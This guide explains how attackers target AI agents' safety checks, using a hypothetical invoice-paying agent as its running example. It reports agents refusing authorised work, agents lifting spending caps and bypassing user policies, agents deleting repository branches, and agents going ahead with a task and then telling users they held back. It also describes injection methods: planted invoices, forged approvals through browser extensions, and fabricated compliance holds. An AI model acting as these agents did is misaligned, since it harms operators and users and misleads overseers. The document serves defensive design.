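# Attacks on an AI Agent's Safety Checks and How to Defend Against Them

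## How an agent's safety checks work and how they can be attacked

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a browser, a shell or a payment system. These tools let it delete files, send messages and move money, so the people who run agents add safety checks. A safety check is any step that determines whether an agent's action may go ahead. The agent itself, a second model, a fixed rule or a person can perform the check.

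In most published attacks on agents, the attacker tries to give the agent a different job, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger. In others, the attacker leaves the job unchanged and targets the safety checks. A forged approval can let a fraudulent payment through, and a false warning can delay a payment that is due. To protect the checks, a defender first needs to know which ones the agent has and what each relies on.

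### The agent loop and indirect prompt injection

Agents work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model first assembles a prompt from the operator's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model then returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

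The weak point is that the agent keeps appending text to its prompt. After a few rounds, the prompt combines the operator's instructions, the user's request and tool output in a single text. Codex attaches roles to messages to indicate how much weight each should have, but the model still has to apply that ranking itself. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "instruction boundary collapse" for cases where the model fails to do so and mistakes data for an instruction.

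Indirect prompt injection exploits this failure. An attacker plants text in content the agent will read, such as a web page or a file, to change what the agent does. Unlike in a direct injection, where the attacker types into the agent's own input, the attacker may never interact with the agent. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) recounts that Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the technique in 2023 on a range of applications built on language models. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US standards institute NIST uses the term "agent hijacking" for indirect injections that lead an agent to take harmful actions.

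The injected text can sit in web pages, documents, repository files, search results, tool responses, and file names and other metadata (*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, 2026). All of this is low-trust content, meaning that outsiders can write to it and the agent reads it while working.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) classes planted content as an injection attack when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to settle. Wording is not a reliable test, because a software project's setup notes are full of commands that an agent ought to follow, and a flat statement of fact can do as much damage as an order. In one of the paper's cases, an agent resolves a dispute over a damaged item, and the user has named the marketplace's order record as the basis for the refund. The record authorises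 $899.99, but the buyer submits evidence for $1,074.99. The buyer's figure is an injection however it is worded, because the buyer has no authority over the amount. If the user had only asked what reason the buyer gave, a false reason would be ordinary misinformation, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer.

### Five kinds of safety check

The first check is the agent's own judgement. Developers train models to refuse suspicious requests and to distrust planted text, and recent models do this well. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded against its latest models with no other safeguard switched on. But Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Anthropic model, so the figure is weak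 evidence about attacks tuned to the model in use. Judgement also fails without an attacker. The incident log behind Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository.

A content screen is a model or filter that examines material before the agent reads it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one that scans file contents, web pages and other tool outputs. When something looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the screen passes the material on with a warning. Such screens can miss a good injection because it looks like normal correspondence. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says they don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because doing so requires detecting a lie, often without the context needed.

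An action reviewer is a separate model that allows or blocks an action the agent proposes. The two best-documented reviewers differ in what they read. Claude Code's reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic strips out the tool results so that instructions on a hostile web page don't reach the reviewer directly. The reviewer in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, which serves Codex, gets a compact transcript that includes relevant tool outputs. It also has a narrower scope, reviewing only requests to act outside the agent's sandbox, the closed-off environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach.

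An approval dialog asks a person to allow or refuse an agent's action. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, and it hired 1,053 testers to see whether they would notice a bad one. Partway through a coding session, a research vendor replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the action reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may well have been careless because none of their own files were at stake, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make the reviewer its default. Still, refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, which looks like fatigue.

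The last kind of check consists of fixed rules and sandboxes. A rule that forbids a command applies whatever the agent has read, but its protection depends on what it covers and who can change it. Codex's sandbox, according to Bolin, applies to the shell tool that comes with Codex and leaves tools from other suppliers to enforce their own limits. A limit also gives little protection if the agent can edit it. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of the ten frontier models they tested bypassed policies set by users and lifted spending caps, as reported in PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). The system in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* addresses this by enforcing its policy in the operating system, in a process that the agent can neither alter nor signal. Even so, it offers no guarantee against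 an attack that uses only permitted operations, such as writing false content into a file that the user asked the agent to edit. Privilege separation extends the same idea by dividing a system so that the part exposed to untrusted content lacks the power to do serious harm.

Products combine these checks, and the order determines which actions reach each one. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code applies the user's own rules first, with some exceptions. It then allows most read-only actions and file edits inside the working directory without review. Only the remaining actions go to the action reviewer, which means that many never reach it. After the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

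### Attacks on the task and attacks on the check

An attack on the task gives the agent a new aim, such as sending a file to an address the attacker chose. An attack on the check plants false evidence for a decision that a person or system already has to make, such as a note saying that a transfer has been cleared. This second kind involves no unusual request, because the agent was going to consider the transfer anyway and the planted text only biases the decision.

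To measure how much this difference matters, Zhang and colleagues built 90 cases in which the harmful outcome stayed the same and only the justification varied. Some planted texts stated an objective. Others made a false claim about the rules, the available options, the consequences of an action, the meaning of a figure or the current state of affairs. With no defence, false claims about rules, options and state succeeded more often than stated objectives, on average across five models. A defence that detects and removes injections cut the success of objective attacks to 2.4%, but claims about state still succeeded 12.1% of the time and claims about the meaning of a figure 9.5%. Restricting the agent to the tool calls its task needs barely helped. Attacks succeeded in 15.4% of runs with this defence and 17.0% without it. That makes sense, because the corrupted refund goes through the same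 tool as the correct one.

That study tested attacks on the agent's own decisions, so its results apply to reviewers and dialogs only by analogy. The models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, are also well behind current ones, so the difference in rates between kinds of claim deserves more attention than the rates themselves.

A single text can attack both an agent's task and its judgement about what is allowed. OpenAI describes an email, reported to it by outside security researchers in 2025, that read like a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring. Among some plausible errands, it told the agent to take an employee's name and address from the inbox and submit them to an outside service. This instruction attacked the task, while a claim that the assistant was authorised to carry it out attacked the agent's judgement about whether it was allowed. In testing, the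 email worked half the time when the user had asked for thorough research across the day's messages. A defender who treats it only as an attack on the task will look for better ways to spot stray commands, and may never ask where real authorisations are kept or why the agent could accept an email in place of one.

### Two ways for a check to be wrong

A safety check can fail by allowing harm or by blocking legitimate work. When an agent refuses or halts over a risk that isn't there, the error is called over-abstention. Attackers can try to cause either kind of failure. In experiments with fake warnings, the attacks aim to block legitimate work.

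A check's false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Lowering one usually raises the other, as happened in the figures Anthropic published for Claude Code's reviewer. A fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in the company's own traffic and let through 6.6% of a set of dangerous actions from real sessions. Adding a slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first one flags, lowered the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the false-negative rate to 17%. The dangerous set held just 52 actions, so 17% means nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

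The 0.4% false-positive rate applies to harmless actions, and the 17% false-negative rate applies to dangerous ones. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 harmless actions and ten dangerous ones. The reviewer blocks 40 harmless actions and about eight dangerous ones, and lets roughly two dangerous ones through. About five out of six blocks are therefore false alarms, despite the low false-positive rate. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a block. In Claude Code, a block normally leads to one retry, in which the agent looks for a safer route. If each block ended the session, the same rate would make long tasks very hard to finish.

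A check can also give no answer, because a service is down or a reply arrives garbled. The check fails closed if the action then stops and fails open if the action goes ahead. The same product can handle these failures differently at different points in the agent's loop. Claude Code denies an action when Anthropic's server returns no verdict on it. But when the reviewer is unavailable to check the work of a subagent, a helper that does part of the main agent's job, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a note advising it to verify the work. Someone therefore has to establish whether each check fails closed at each point in the loop.

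### A map of the checks

The first step in protecting an agent is to list its safety checks. For each one, the list records what the check decides, what inputs it reads, who can write to those inputs, and what happens if the check is wrong or returns no result.

In a hypothetical example, an agent reads supplier emails and pays invoices. It compares each invoice with a purchase order and looks up the bank account in the company's supplier register. The register is an authoritative record, meaning a source that the operator controls and treats as settling a fact. An accounts manager must approve any payment above €5,000.

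| Check | What it decides | What it reads | Who can write to that | If it is wrong or silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own judgement | Whether the invoice is genuine and due | Email, attachment, purchase order, its notes on earlier invoices | Anyone who can send email; purchasing staff; the agent | Wrong: it proposes a false payment or holds a real one. Silent: nothing happens |
| Content screen | Whether the email reaches the agent | Email and attachment | Anyone who can send email | Wrong: planted text gets in, or a real invoice sits in quarantine. Silent: the email goes through unscreened (fails open) |
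| Action reviewer | Whether the payment may proceed | Payment request, purchase order, the agent's summary of the email | The agent; purchasing staff; the email's sender, by way of the summary | Wrong: a false payment proceeds or a real one stops. Silent: the payment waits (fails closed) |
| Approval dialog | Whether a payment above €5,000 may leave | Payee, amount and reason, as the agent words them | The agent; the email's sender, by way of the agent's wording | Wrong: the money leaves, or a real invoice goes unpaid. Silent: the payment waits, perhaps past its due date |
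| Fixed rules | Whether the account is on the register and the total is under a daily cap | Supplier register, cap setting | Accounts staff; administrators | Wrong: false payments pass, or real ones bounce. Silent: the bank connection refuses the payment |

The fourth column takes the most work because it requires tracing each input back to its origin. The reviewer and the dialog both read text that the agent wrote after reading the email, although that text looks like internal material. So four of the five checks depend at least partly on words that the sender chose. A single persuasive email could mislead all four, so they are not independent safeguards. The map also shows a content screen that fails open, which the company could probably fix in an afternoon.

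Companies already have defences of this sort for human staff. The clerk who receives an invoice, for example, generally doesn't release the money. An agent can undo this separation without anyone intending it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that a company that gives an AI access to email, procurement and payments can end up with all its financial controls inside one identity. Criminals have started writing text aimed at such agents. Trent's *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 the security firm Sublime Security observed a run of fake invoices for around $88,000, addressed mostly to financial controllers, with hidden text for any email agent that might process them. The messages also contained invented reply chains, which shows that a sender can make up the earlier "conversation" in an email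 as well as the rest of it.

The last column shows where a mistake would be permanent. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides, tests four boundaries against an attack in which a comment in a proposed code change tries to make an agent upload a secret key. Restoring the files from a saved checkpoint can't undo the upload. A permission prompt works if the person reads it. A sandbox stops the attack if it keeps the agent away from the key or from unapproved network addresses. Payments are like disclosures in this respect. Restoring the invoice agent to yesterday's state doesn't return the money, so the agent's checks have to stop a bad payment before it is made.

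### What the attacker can write to

What the map shows depends on how much the attacker can control. The weaker attacker can write only low-trust content. Zhang and colleagues assume this attacker is a vendor or buyer who can fill in their own documents but cannot alter anyone else's data, the user's request or the agent's instructions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) assumes an attacker with no more access than this, but one who knows which defence is in place and designs the attack around it, which is called an adaptive attack. This attacker controls at least one untrusted channel but not the layer that enforces the rules. The supplier register is decisive against such an attacker because, however persuasive an email requesting a new bank account is, the fixed rule still compares the account with the register.

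A stronger attacker can add the false account to the authoritative register itself, perhaps with a staff member's stolen login. The rule then works as designed but approves the payment. Improving the agent, the screen or the reviewer doesn't help much as long as they all rely on the register. Protection has to come from controlling who may edit the register and who confirms each edit, and from keeping a log of changes.

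In practice, the two attackers can be hard to separate, because a record can belong to the operator and still contain a field that outsiders fill in. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe such a flaw at the Dutch bank Bunq. The assistant read customers' transaction records, which are official bank data, but whoever sends a transfer writes its description. By sending €0.02, an attacker could make the assistant pass a credible phishing message to the account holder. Vissers and Van hamme found the problem in testing and helped the bank secure the assistant. The map should therefore answer "who can write to that" for each field.

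The agent's own permissions can also let untrusted data into a trusted source. If the invoice agent may update the register when a supplier reports new bank details, anyone who can send a convincing email has a way to change the register, and the company's one strong check becomes as weak as the rest. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* uses a strict rule that suits this problem. It trusts only the system prompt and the user's direct input, with a caveat about the user's input, and treats tool results, stored memory and the outputs of other agents as untrusted.

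### Testing whether the map is complete

A map of an agent's inputs drawn from memory tends to cover those that people already worry about, which for an invoice agent means email. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides a list to check the map against. It tested seven agents on 750 tasks in food delivery, in-store services and travel booking, and grouped attacks by the five surfaces where an attacker's influence can enter. An attacker with access only to exposed inputs can use the user's instructions and the external environment. Two more surfaces, the agent's memory and the feedback from tools that do not themselves interact with the outside world, require access to the agent's internal state. The fifth is the agent's codebase, which includes its governing prompts.

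The invoice map is missing several items from that list. It covers the environment, where the emails are, and mentions the agent's notes. It leaves out the channel staff use to give the agent tasks. If that channel is a shared chat room, more people can instruct the agent than the accounts department thinks. The map also omits what the payment system returns after a call and who operates that system. It lists the daily cap but not the €5,000 threshold, the agent's system prompt or the reviewer's instructions, all of which someone can edit.

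These omissions matter because agents in the benchmark were most easily fooled through the surfaces that this map neglects. In the delivery tasks, Zheng and colleagues added the applicable safety rules to each agent's prompt. Average attack success fell from 20.3% to 4.6% for user instructions and from 11.1% to 4.4% for the environment, but attacks through tool feedback still succeeded 45.3% of the time and attacks through the codebase 43.4%. In one example, a forged return message from an ordering tool led agents to place orders without the user's confirmation. Letting the models reason at length made codebase attacks more successful in all four models that allowed the comparison, by as much as 42 percentage points, apparently because the models used the extra reasoning to justify what they had already accepted.

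These percentages assume the attacker already has access, and forging a payment system's reply is much harder than sending an email. The models tested are also older and weaker than those that companies deploy at the end of 2026. The rows are still worth filling in. For the payment system's replies and the agent's configuration, a better-worded prompt is unlikely to be enough, and the useful entry on the map is a short list of the people and programs that can write to them.

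## Deciding whether a warning is a reason to stop

Suppose the invoice agent opens a supplier's email and finds a note in the attachment saying that the compliance department has frozen all payments to this supplier. The purchase order matches, the bank account is on the register, and the register shows no freeze. Paying would be a mistake if the note is true, but if an outsider made it up, holding the payment gives the outsider what they wanted.

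The agent has to judge both the claimed risk and the authority of its source. If a note says payments are frozen, for example, the agent has to consider how much harm it would do by paying during a real freeze, and whether the note's writer could impose a freeze or know about one. An agent that considers only the risk will stop for anyone who describes a serious enough danger, including an attacker who invents one.

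Attacks that block legitimate work predate today's agents. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) describes an attack on retrieval systems, which look up documents before replying. The attacker plants documents that stop the system from answering chosen questions. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes how attackers can overload the models that guard an agent. A false warning can also block legitimate work, and the attacker only needs the agent to read and believe it.

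Developers' published rules for their models cover part of the problem. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives tool outputs and quoted text no authority by default. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, treats instructions in documents and search results as information and not as commands. These rules don't settle how an agent should respond to a warning that gives information without commanding anything. The constitution also allows Claude to be less wary of unverified text that asks for more caution, but that passage is about text in a user's message that claims to come from the operator. Its example is a request not to swear, which has almost no downside. Holding a payment does have a downside, and an agent that is equally lenient with documents will be easy to stop with a false warning.

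### Why operators ask for caution

Operators have good reason to want agents that stop more readily. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated work environments. Each pair is a legitimate task and a copy with one change that gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask. In one altered copy, a file's metadata gives its version as 2024 while the official registry gives 2025. An agent scores on a pair only if it does the legitimate task and stops on the altered one, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

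The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the legitimate tasks but only 59.1% of the altered ones. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with 28% of pairs right. Where the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of the failures were cases in which the agent carried on after a tool result had already shown that reason. In 115 runs, the agent went ahead and then told the user that it had held back.

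Other benchmarks show agents refusing work they should do. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) separately varied how risky a task looked and whether the agent had permission to do it. GPT-5.5 avoided unsafe actions in 99.5% of the routine-looking tasks it had no permission for, but it completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky. An agent can be as safe and still complete more authorised work, since Kimi K3 avoided unsafe actions at the same rate and completed 58.7% of the risky-looking authorised tasks.

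How often an agent refuses is a poor guide to whether it refuses the right actions. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2026) counts a refusal as an error whenever the policy in force permits the action, however suspicious the request sounds. Of the 13 models tested, Mistral Large 3 had the highest rates of both over-refusal (33%) and unsafe completions (58%), while GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest, at 7% and 2%.

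An agent can also stop unnecessarily when there is no attacker. In *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark that gives research problems to coding agents, some agents declined to edit their assigned files because the files might be malicious and from a third party. The developers added a statement to every prompt saying that the files belonged to the agent, but Claude Opus 4.7 still refused in one run.

### False warnings under a caution-first instruction

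Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, used AgentAbstain's tasks to measure how easily a false warning stops an agent, and what happens when the operator tells the agent to put caution first. Xiao started with the 63 pairs that involve conflicting evidence or a risk discovered during the work. In 51 of them, across about 21 environments, the agent's tools returned a free-text field that could carry a warning. The other 12 used interfaces that dropped such text.

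For each of the 51, Xiao copied the legitimate task and added a fabricated compliance hold in low-trust content. The approval records stayed in order, so the right response was still to do the task, after a check if necessary.

Xiao counted a failure as over-abstention only when the agent completed the clean version of the task, without the warning, and failed the copy with the warning. An agent can fail for many reasons, such as misusing a tool, and the clean version shows whether it could do the task at all. Each model did the tasks with its ordinary prompt and again with a caution-first instruction to look for any sign of risk before a consequential action, and to stop and report if it found one.

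| Model | Over-abstention, ordinary prompt | Over-abstention, caution-first | Clean tasks completed, ordinary prompt | Clean tasks completed, caution-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3-flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96% | 96% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98% | 90% |
| gpt-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88% | 71% |

The gemini-3-flash result should worry operators most. A company that tested the instruction on ordinary work would have seen 96% of tasks completed both with and without it, and would have concluded that the extra caution did no harm. But when a false warning was present, the instruction raised the number of blocked tasks from 5 to 44 out of 51.

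The increase for gpt-5.4 looks small partly because of how Xiao defined the measure. A pair can count as over-abstention only if the model completes the clean version, and the caution-first instruction made gpt-5.4 fail about nine more clean tasks. Among the pairs whose clean version it completed, the warning kept the model from completing the task in about 31% under the ordinary prompt and 58% under caution-first.

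These figures reflect the instruction more than how gullible the models are. The operator told the agent to stop at any sign of risk, and a false warning is a sign of risk, so an agent that halted was following instructions. Because the operator didn't specify whose warnings count, anyone who could write to a document could stop the work. The warning was even marked as unverified and external. In one run, deepseek-v4-pro noticed that the metadata listed the file as approved with no restrictions, but still treated the warning as authoritative. On another task, under the same instruction, it ran the restriction and status checks, found nothing and discounted the warning.

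Xiao ran each task once per condition, and gpt-5.4 judged all the responses, including its own. The 95% confidence intervals for gemini-3-flash are far apart, at 4–21% and 74–93%, while those for gpt-5.4 overlap. But a repeat with gpt-5.4, on 15 tasks with three runs each, supports the effect. When the warning was false, completion fell from 64% to 31% under caution-first, dropping on eight tasks and rising on none. Newer models may well do better on the same tasks, although any improvement in following instructions will also apply to bad instructions.

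### Whether the wording of a warning matters

Xiao also tested whether agents respond to the risk itself or to alarming language. In seven document tasks, the file was under a litigation hold, which a company places on documents relevant to a lawsuit. One version announced the hold in emphatic warning language, and the other stated the facts of the case plainly. Xiao counted stopping as correct in both.

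The emphatic version stopped deepseek-v4-pro every time, and the plain version never did. The rates were 95% and 48% for gpt-5.4, and 43% and 14% for gemini-3-flash. In one plain-facts run, deepseek-v4-pro emailed the report to all employees as approved. If this pattern were general, agents would be easy to stop with an emphatic false alarm and likely to miss a real risk described plainly.

The evidence for a general pattern is thin. With seven pairs, the lowest possible p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 0.016, when every pair goes the same way. Only deepseek-v4-pro reached it. The emphatic version also stated what the agent must not do, so the models may have responded to the explicit prohibition rather than to the vocabulary. A litigation hold normally requires a company to preserve a document, not to stop circulating it, so an agent that read the plain facts and sent the file may have understood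 them correctly, even though it broke the experiment's rule.

The result also failed to replicate when Xiao tested tasks about writing and publishing documents. The gap between emphatic and plain wording was zero for deepseek-v4-pro, 43 percentage points for gpt-5.4 and minus 14 for gemini-3-flash, and none of these gaps was statistically significant. Operators can test their own agent by describing the same real risk in both styles and comparing how it behaves.

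### Verifying a warning before stopping

Xiao tested a defence called Verify-Before-Abstain, which labels records with their provenance and tells the agent not to stop merely because of a warning from a low-trust source. The agent first looks for confirmation in an official record, a verification tool or the content itself. If it finds that the risk is real, it stops and escalates, even if the source of the warning is unreliable. If nothing supports the warning, it continues and may mention the warning to the user.

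The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed with a false warning present, for 15 document-analysis tasks and 16 publishing tasks.

| Tasks | Model | Ordinary prompt | Caution-first | Verify-Before-Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document analysis | deepseek-v4-pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| Document analysis | gpt-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| Document analysis | gemini-3-flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |
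| Publishing | deepseek-v4-pro | 69% | 19% | 75% |
| Publishing | gpt-5.4 | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| Publishing | gemini-3-flash | 81% | 38% | 75% |

Verification greatly improved task completion over the caution-first prompt, but much less over the ordinary prompt. Compared with the ordinary prompt, it gained three document analysis tasks for deepseek-v4-pro and one for gpt-5.4, while gemini-3-flash had no room to improve. In publishing, deepseek-v4-pro gained one task, gemini-3-flash lost one and gpt-5.4 lost two. So most of the recovery came from dropping the caution-first instruction, and an operator who never added that instruction should expect verification to add few completed tasks. The better argument for verification is that it might let an operator ask for caution without giving outsiders a way to halt the agent.

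A larger experiment supports the idea that agents can complete more authorised tasks while also becoming safer. Yang and colleagues trained a small module that revises an agent's reasoning just before each action, using what the agent has learned during the task. Across ten configurations, completion of authorised tasks that looked risky rose by an average of 18.2 percentage points, and safety on unauthorised tasks that looked routine rose by 5.4 points.

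### Forged labels, altered records and confidential data

An attacker may also try to fake the evidence an agent uses to verify a warning. Xiao first forged only the provenance label, so that the warning appeared to come from a trusted system, and left the approval records unchanged. In document analysis this made little difference. Deepseek-v4-pro abstained in 0% of tasks with either label, gpt-5.4 in 20% with forged labels and 27% with accurate ones, and gemini-3-flash in 7% and 0%. In the transcripts, agents checked the approval data instead of relying on the label. In publishing, gemini-3-flash abstained in 38% of tasks with forged labels, up from 25% (a difference of two tasks out of 16), while the other two models abstained slightly less.

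Xiao then altered the approval records themselves to show the document as withdrawn. Abstention in document analysis rose to 100%, 93% and 93%. The agents were right to abstain, because the source the operator had told them to trust now showed a hold. As with the supplier register, the defence is to control who can edit the records. In the publishing tasks, however, the models abstained only 62% to 69% of the time after the records were altered, so in roughly a third of cases they failed to stop for a hold that the official record confirmed.

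Xiao supplied the provenance labels in the experiment, so it doesn't show how a working system would produce reliable ones. A sensible approach is to have the program that fetches the content attach the label in a field the content can't overwrite, since whoever writes a document also controls any label inside it.

An agent that learns to discount low-trust warnings might also discount a true one. To test for this, Xiao put synthetic health records and identity numbers into files, along with a low-trust note pointing them out. In document analysis, deepseek-v4-pro disclosed the data in none of seven tasks under the ordinary prompt and in one of seven with verification, while gpt-5.4 never disclosed it. Leaks were more common in publishing, where deepseek-v4-pro disclosed the data in three of seven tasks under the ordinary prompt and two with verification. The count went from two to three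 for gpt-5.4 and from four to one for gemini-3-flash.

Those numbers are too small to show whether verification helps or hurts confidentiality, but agents using it still leaked confidential data in six of 21 publishing runs. An operator who adopts verification needs to measure leaks separately from completed work, and shouldn't rely on the agent's judgement alone to prevent them.

### A decision procedure

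The experiments suggest four questions for an agent that meets a warning, or the person designing its instructions. The agent should answer them before taking any step it can't undo. In tests by Liu and colleagues, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, and by then stopping didn't help the traveller.

Whether the agent should stop depends on who could have written the warning, which the map of the agent's inputs should show for each field. If only the operator's staff or systems can write to the field containing the warning, the agent should stop. This includes a warning from the operator's content screen, as long as it arrives through a channel that outsiders can't use. If outsiders can write to the field, the agent should treat the warning as a claim to check.

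To check a warning, the agent should name the record or content that would settle the matter and look there. If the warning says a hold is in place, a record showing no hold counts against it only if a real hold would appear in that record. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends a pause that blocks the next tool call, identifies what is missing and allows one limited check. The agent then either continues or hands the decision to someone else. The limit matters because a long investigation of a false warning also keeps the agent from its work. Each pause leaves a record of what was missing, what the agent did about it and how it turned out, for people to review later. In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios, enforcing these pauses while the agent ran blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions and preserved 75–92% usability on authorised work.

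Pausing is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the warning is true, *L* is the loss from acting if it is true, and *C* is the loss from pausing.

Suppose the invoice is for €40,000 and, in the company's experience, 2% of such notes are true. Paying at once carries an expected loss of €800, so looking into the note is worthwhile if it costs €200 in staff time. If an open-ended hold would cost €8,000 because the supplier would suspend deliveries, the note alone doesn't justify one.

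Now suppose the supplier register would show nine out of ten real freezes and never shows a false one. If it shows nothing, the probability that the note is true falls to

(0.02 × 0.1) / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98) ≈ 0.2%

and the expected loss from paying falls to about €80, which is less than the cost of another €200 check. The agent should pay and mention the note in its report.

This calculation treats each warning separately, but an attacker can send many. Fifty false notes a month would cost the company €10,000 in checks, even though each check was reasonable by itself. The company should automate the lookup, which costs almost nothing, and ask a person only when the lookup is inconclusive. Fewer requests also reduce approval fatigue. For an action that could cause very large or permanent harm, such as publishing personal data, even a small probability that the warning is true justifies asking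 someone.

An operator can build these answers into the agent's instructions. The operator can list the records that can impose a hold, tell the agent to check them when it finds a warning elsewhere, and name the person to ask if the records don't settle it. These instructions would replace an order to stop at any sign of risk.

### A true warning from an untrusted source

A procedure for resisting false warnings also has to work when a stranger is telling the truth. Suppose an unknown sender correctly warns the accounts department that a criminal has taken over a supplier's mailbox, and that the bank details the supplier supposedly changed last week belong to the criminal. An agent that ignores outsiders would pay the criminal. Stopping at every warning would prevent that payment, but the agent would also stop for every false warning.

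Anyone could have written the email, so the agent treats it as a claim to check. The supplier register lists the new account as valid, but this can't refute the email, which alleges that the register is wrong. The agent needs evidence that the alleged fraud couldn't have altered. The register's change log shows a new account added last week, which is consistent with the email. Calling the supplier on the phone number on file before the change would settle the question.

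The call takes perhaps fifteen minutes, and the company may never recover the money if it pays the wrong account. So the agent holds the payment, passes the email and the log entry to a member of staff, and carries on with the other invoices. If the supplier denies making the change, the company stops the payment because of the supplier's answer, so the stranger's lack of authority no longer matters. If the supplier confirms the change, the company pays the same afternoon.

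Some warnings are easier to verify because the evidence is in the content itself. If an unknown sender claims that an attachment contains employees' medical records, the agent can examine the attachment. If it finds the records, it shouldn't forward the file, no matter who sent the warning.

The company can also use the bank-details case as a test. It can run the same email twice in a simulated accounts system, once with a log that shows last week's change and once with a log that shows the same account for three years. The agent should hold the payment in the first run and release it in the second.

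## Deciding whether an approval is genuine

The invoice agent may also encounter a claim that supports making a payment rather than stopping it. Suppose a supplier bills the company for €12,400, which is above the €5,000 threshold, and the email thread contains a line in the accounts manager's name approving the payment. Whoever sent the email could have typed that line. If the agent believes a false approval, the company loses the money, whereas believing a false warning causes a delay.

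A valid approval must come from an identified person with the authority to give it, through a channel that the attacker can't write to. It must also cover a specific action and have a time limit and a defined scope, such as one payment or every payment this month.

| Condition | A valid approval for this invoice | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Person with authority | The accounts manager, signed in to the manager's own account | A purchasing clerk approves, or someone else uses the manager's open session |
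| Specific action | €12,400 to the account on the supplier register, for invoice 2291 | The manager approved "the supplier's invoice", and two are open |
| Scope | One payment | The agent pays a second instalment on the same approval |
| Time limit | Valid until Friday | The agent relies on an approval that predates a change in the supplier's bank details |
| Channel | The approvals database, which only the approvals application can write to | The agent takes the approval from an email thread |

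Bad approvals come about in three ways. Someone forges an approval that nobody gave, the agent stretches a real approval to cover a different action, or a false record makes a precondition look satisfied. A fix for one often doesn't prevent the others. A stronger login makes forgery harder, for example, but it doesn't help if the agent reuses last month's approval.

### Forged approvals

The line in the email is the easy case, because the operator can tell the agent to ignore approvals that arrive by email. Software can also forge an approval in the place where the real one belongs. *ThisBash Escape*, by Weizman, a researcher at the firm Forever Security, describes such a flaw in Dispatch, a feature that lets people send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's agent for personal computers. Weizman found that an ordinary signed-in session on the claude.ai website could also send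 those tasks. Claude asked for approval before acting, but the request appeared on a web page, and a browser extension with control of that page could answer it. In the test, the extension got Claude to run Weizman's code on the computer. Claude hesitated at one point but continued after another message in the user's name.

Weizman concludes that a signed-in web session is not, by itself, evidence that the user authorised a command. Likewise, the accounts manager's open session on the approvals website shows only that something is using the account, and that could be an extension in the manager's browser.

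Anthropic accepted the report as valid in May 2026 and closed it as a duplicate of an issue it had already found, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026). In October the company told the researchers it would retire Dispatch. The feature closed to new users in early November, but some existing users could still run it. Weizman argues that two other Claude features share the weakness, though the write-up includes no test of them.

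In May, the security firm LayerX showed that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, obeyed any script running on claude.ai, including scripts injected by another extension, and that such scripts could bypass the steps where the user confirms an action. Borah (2026) reports in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* that researchers got around Anthropic's first fix within a day. As part of its response, Anthropic limited outside callers to nine preset tasks.

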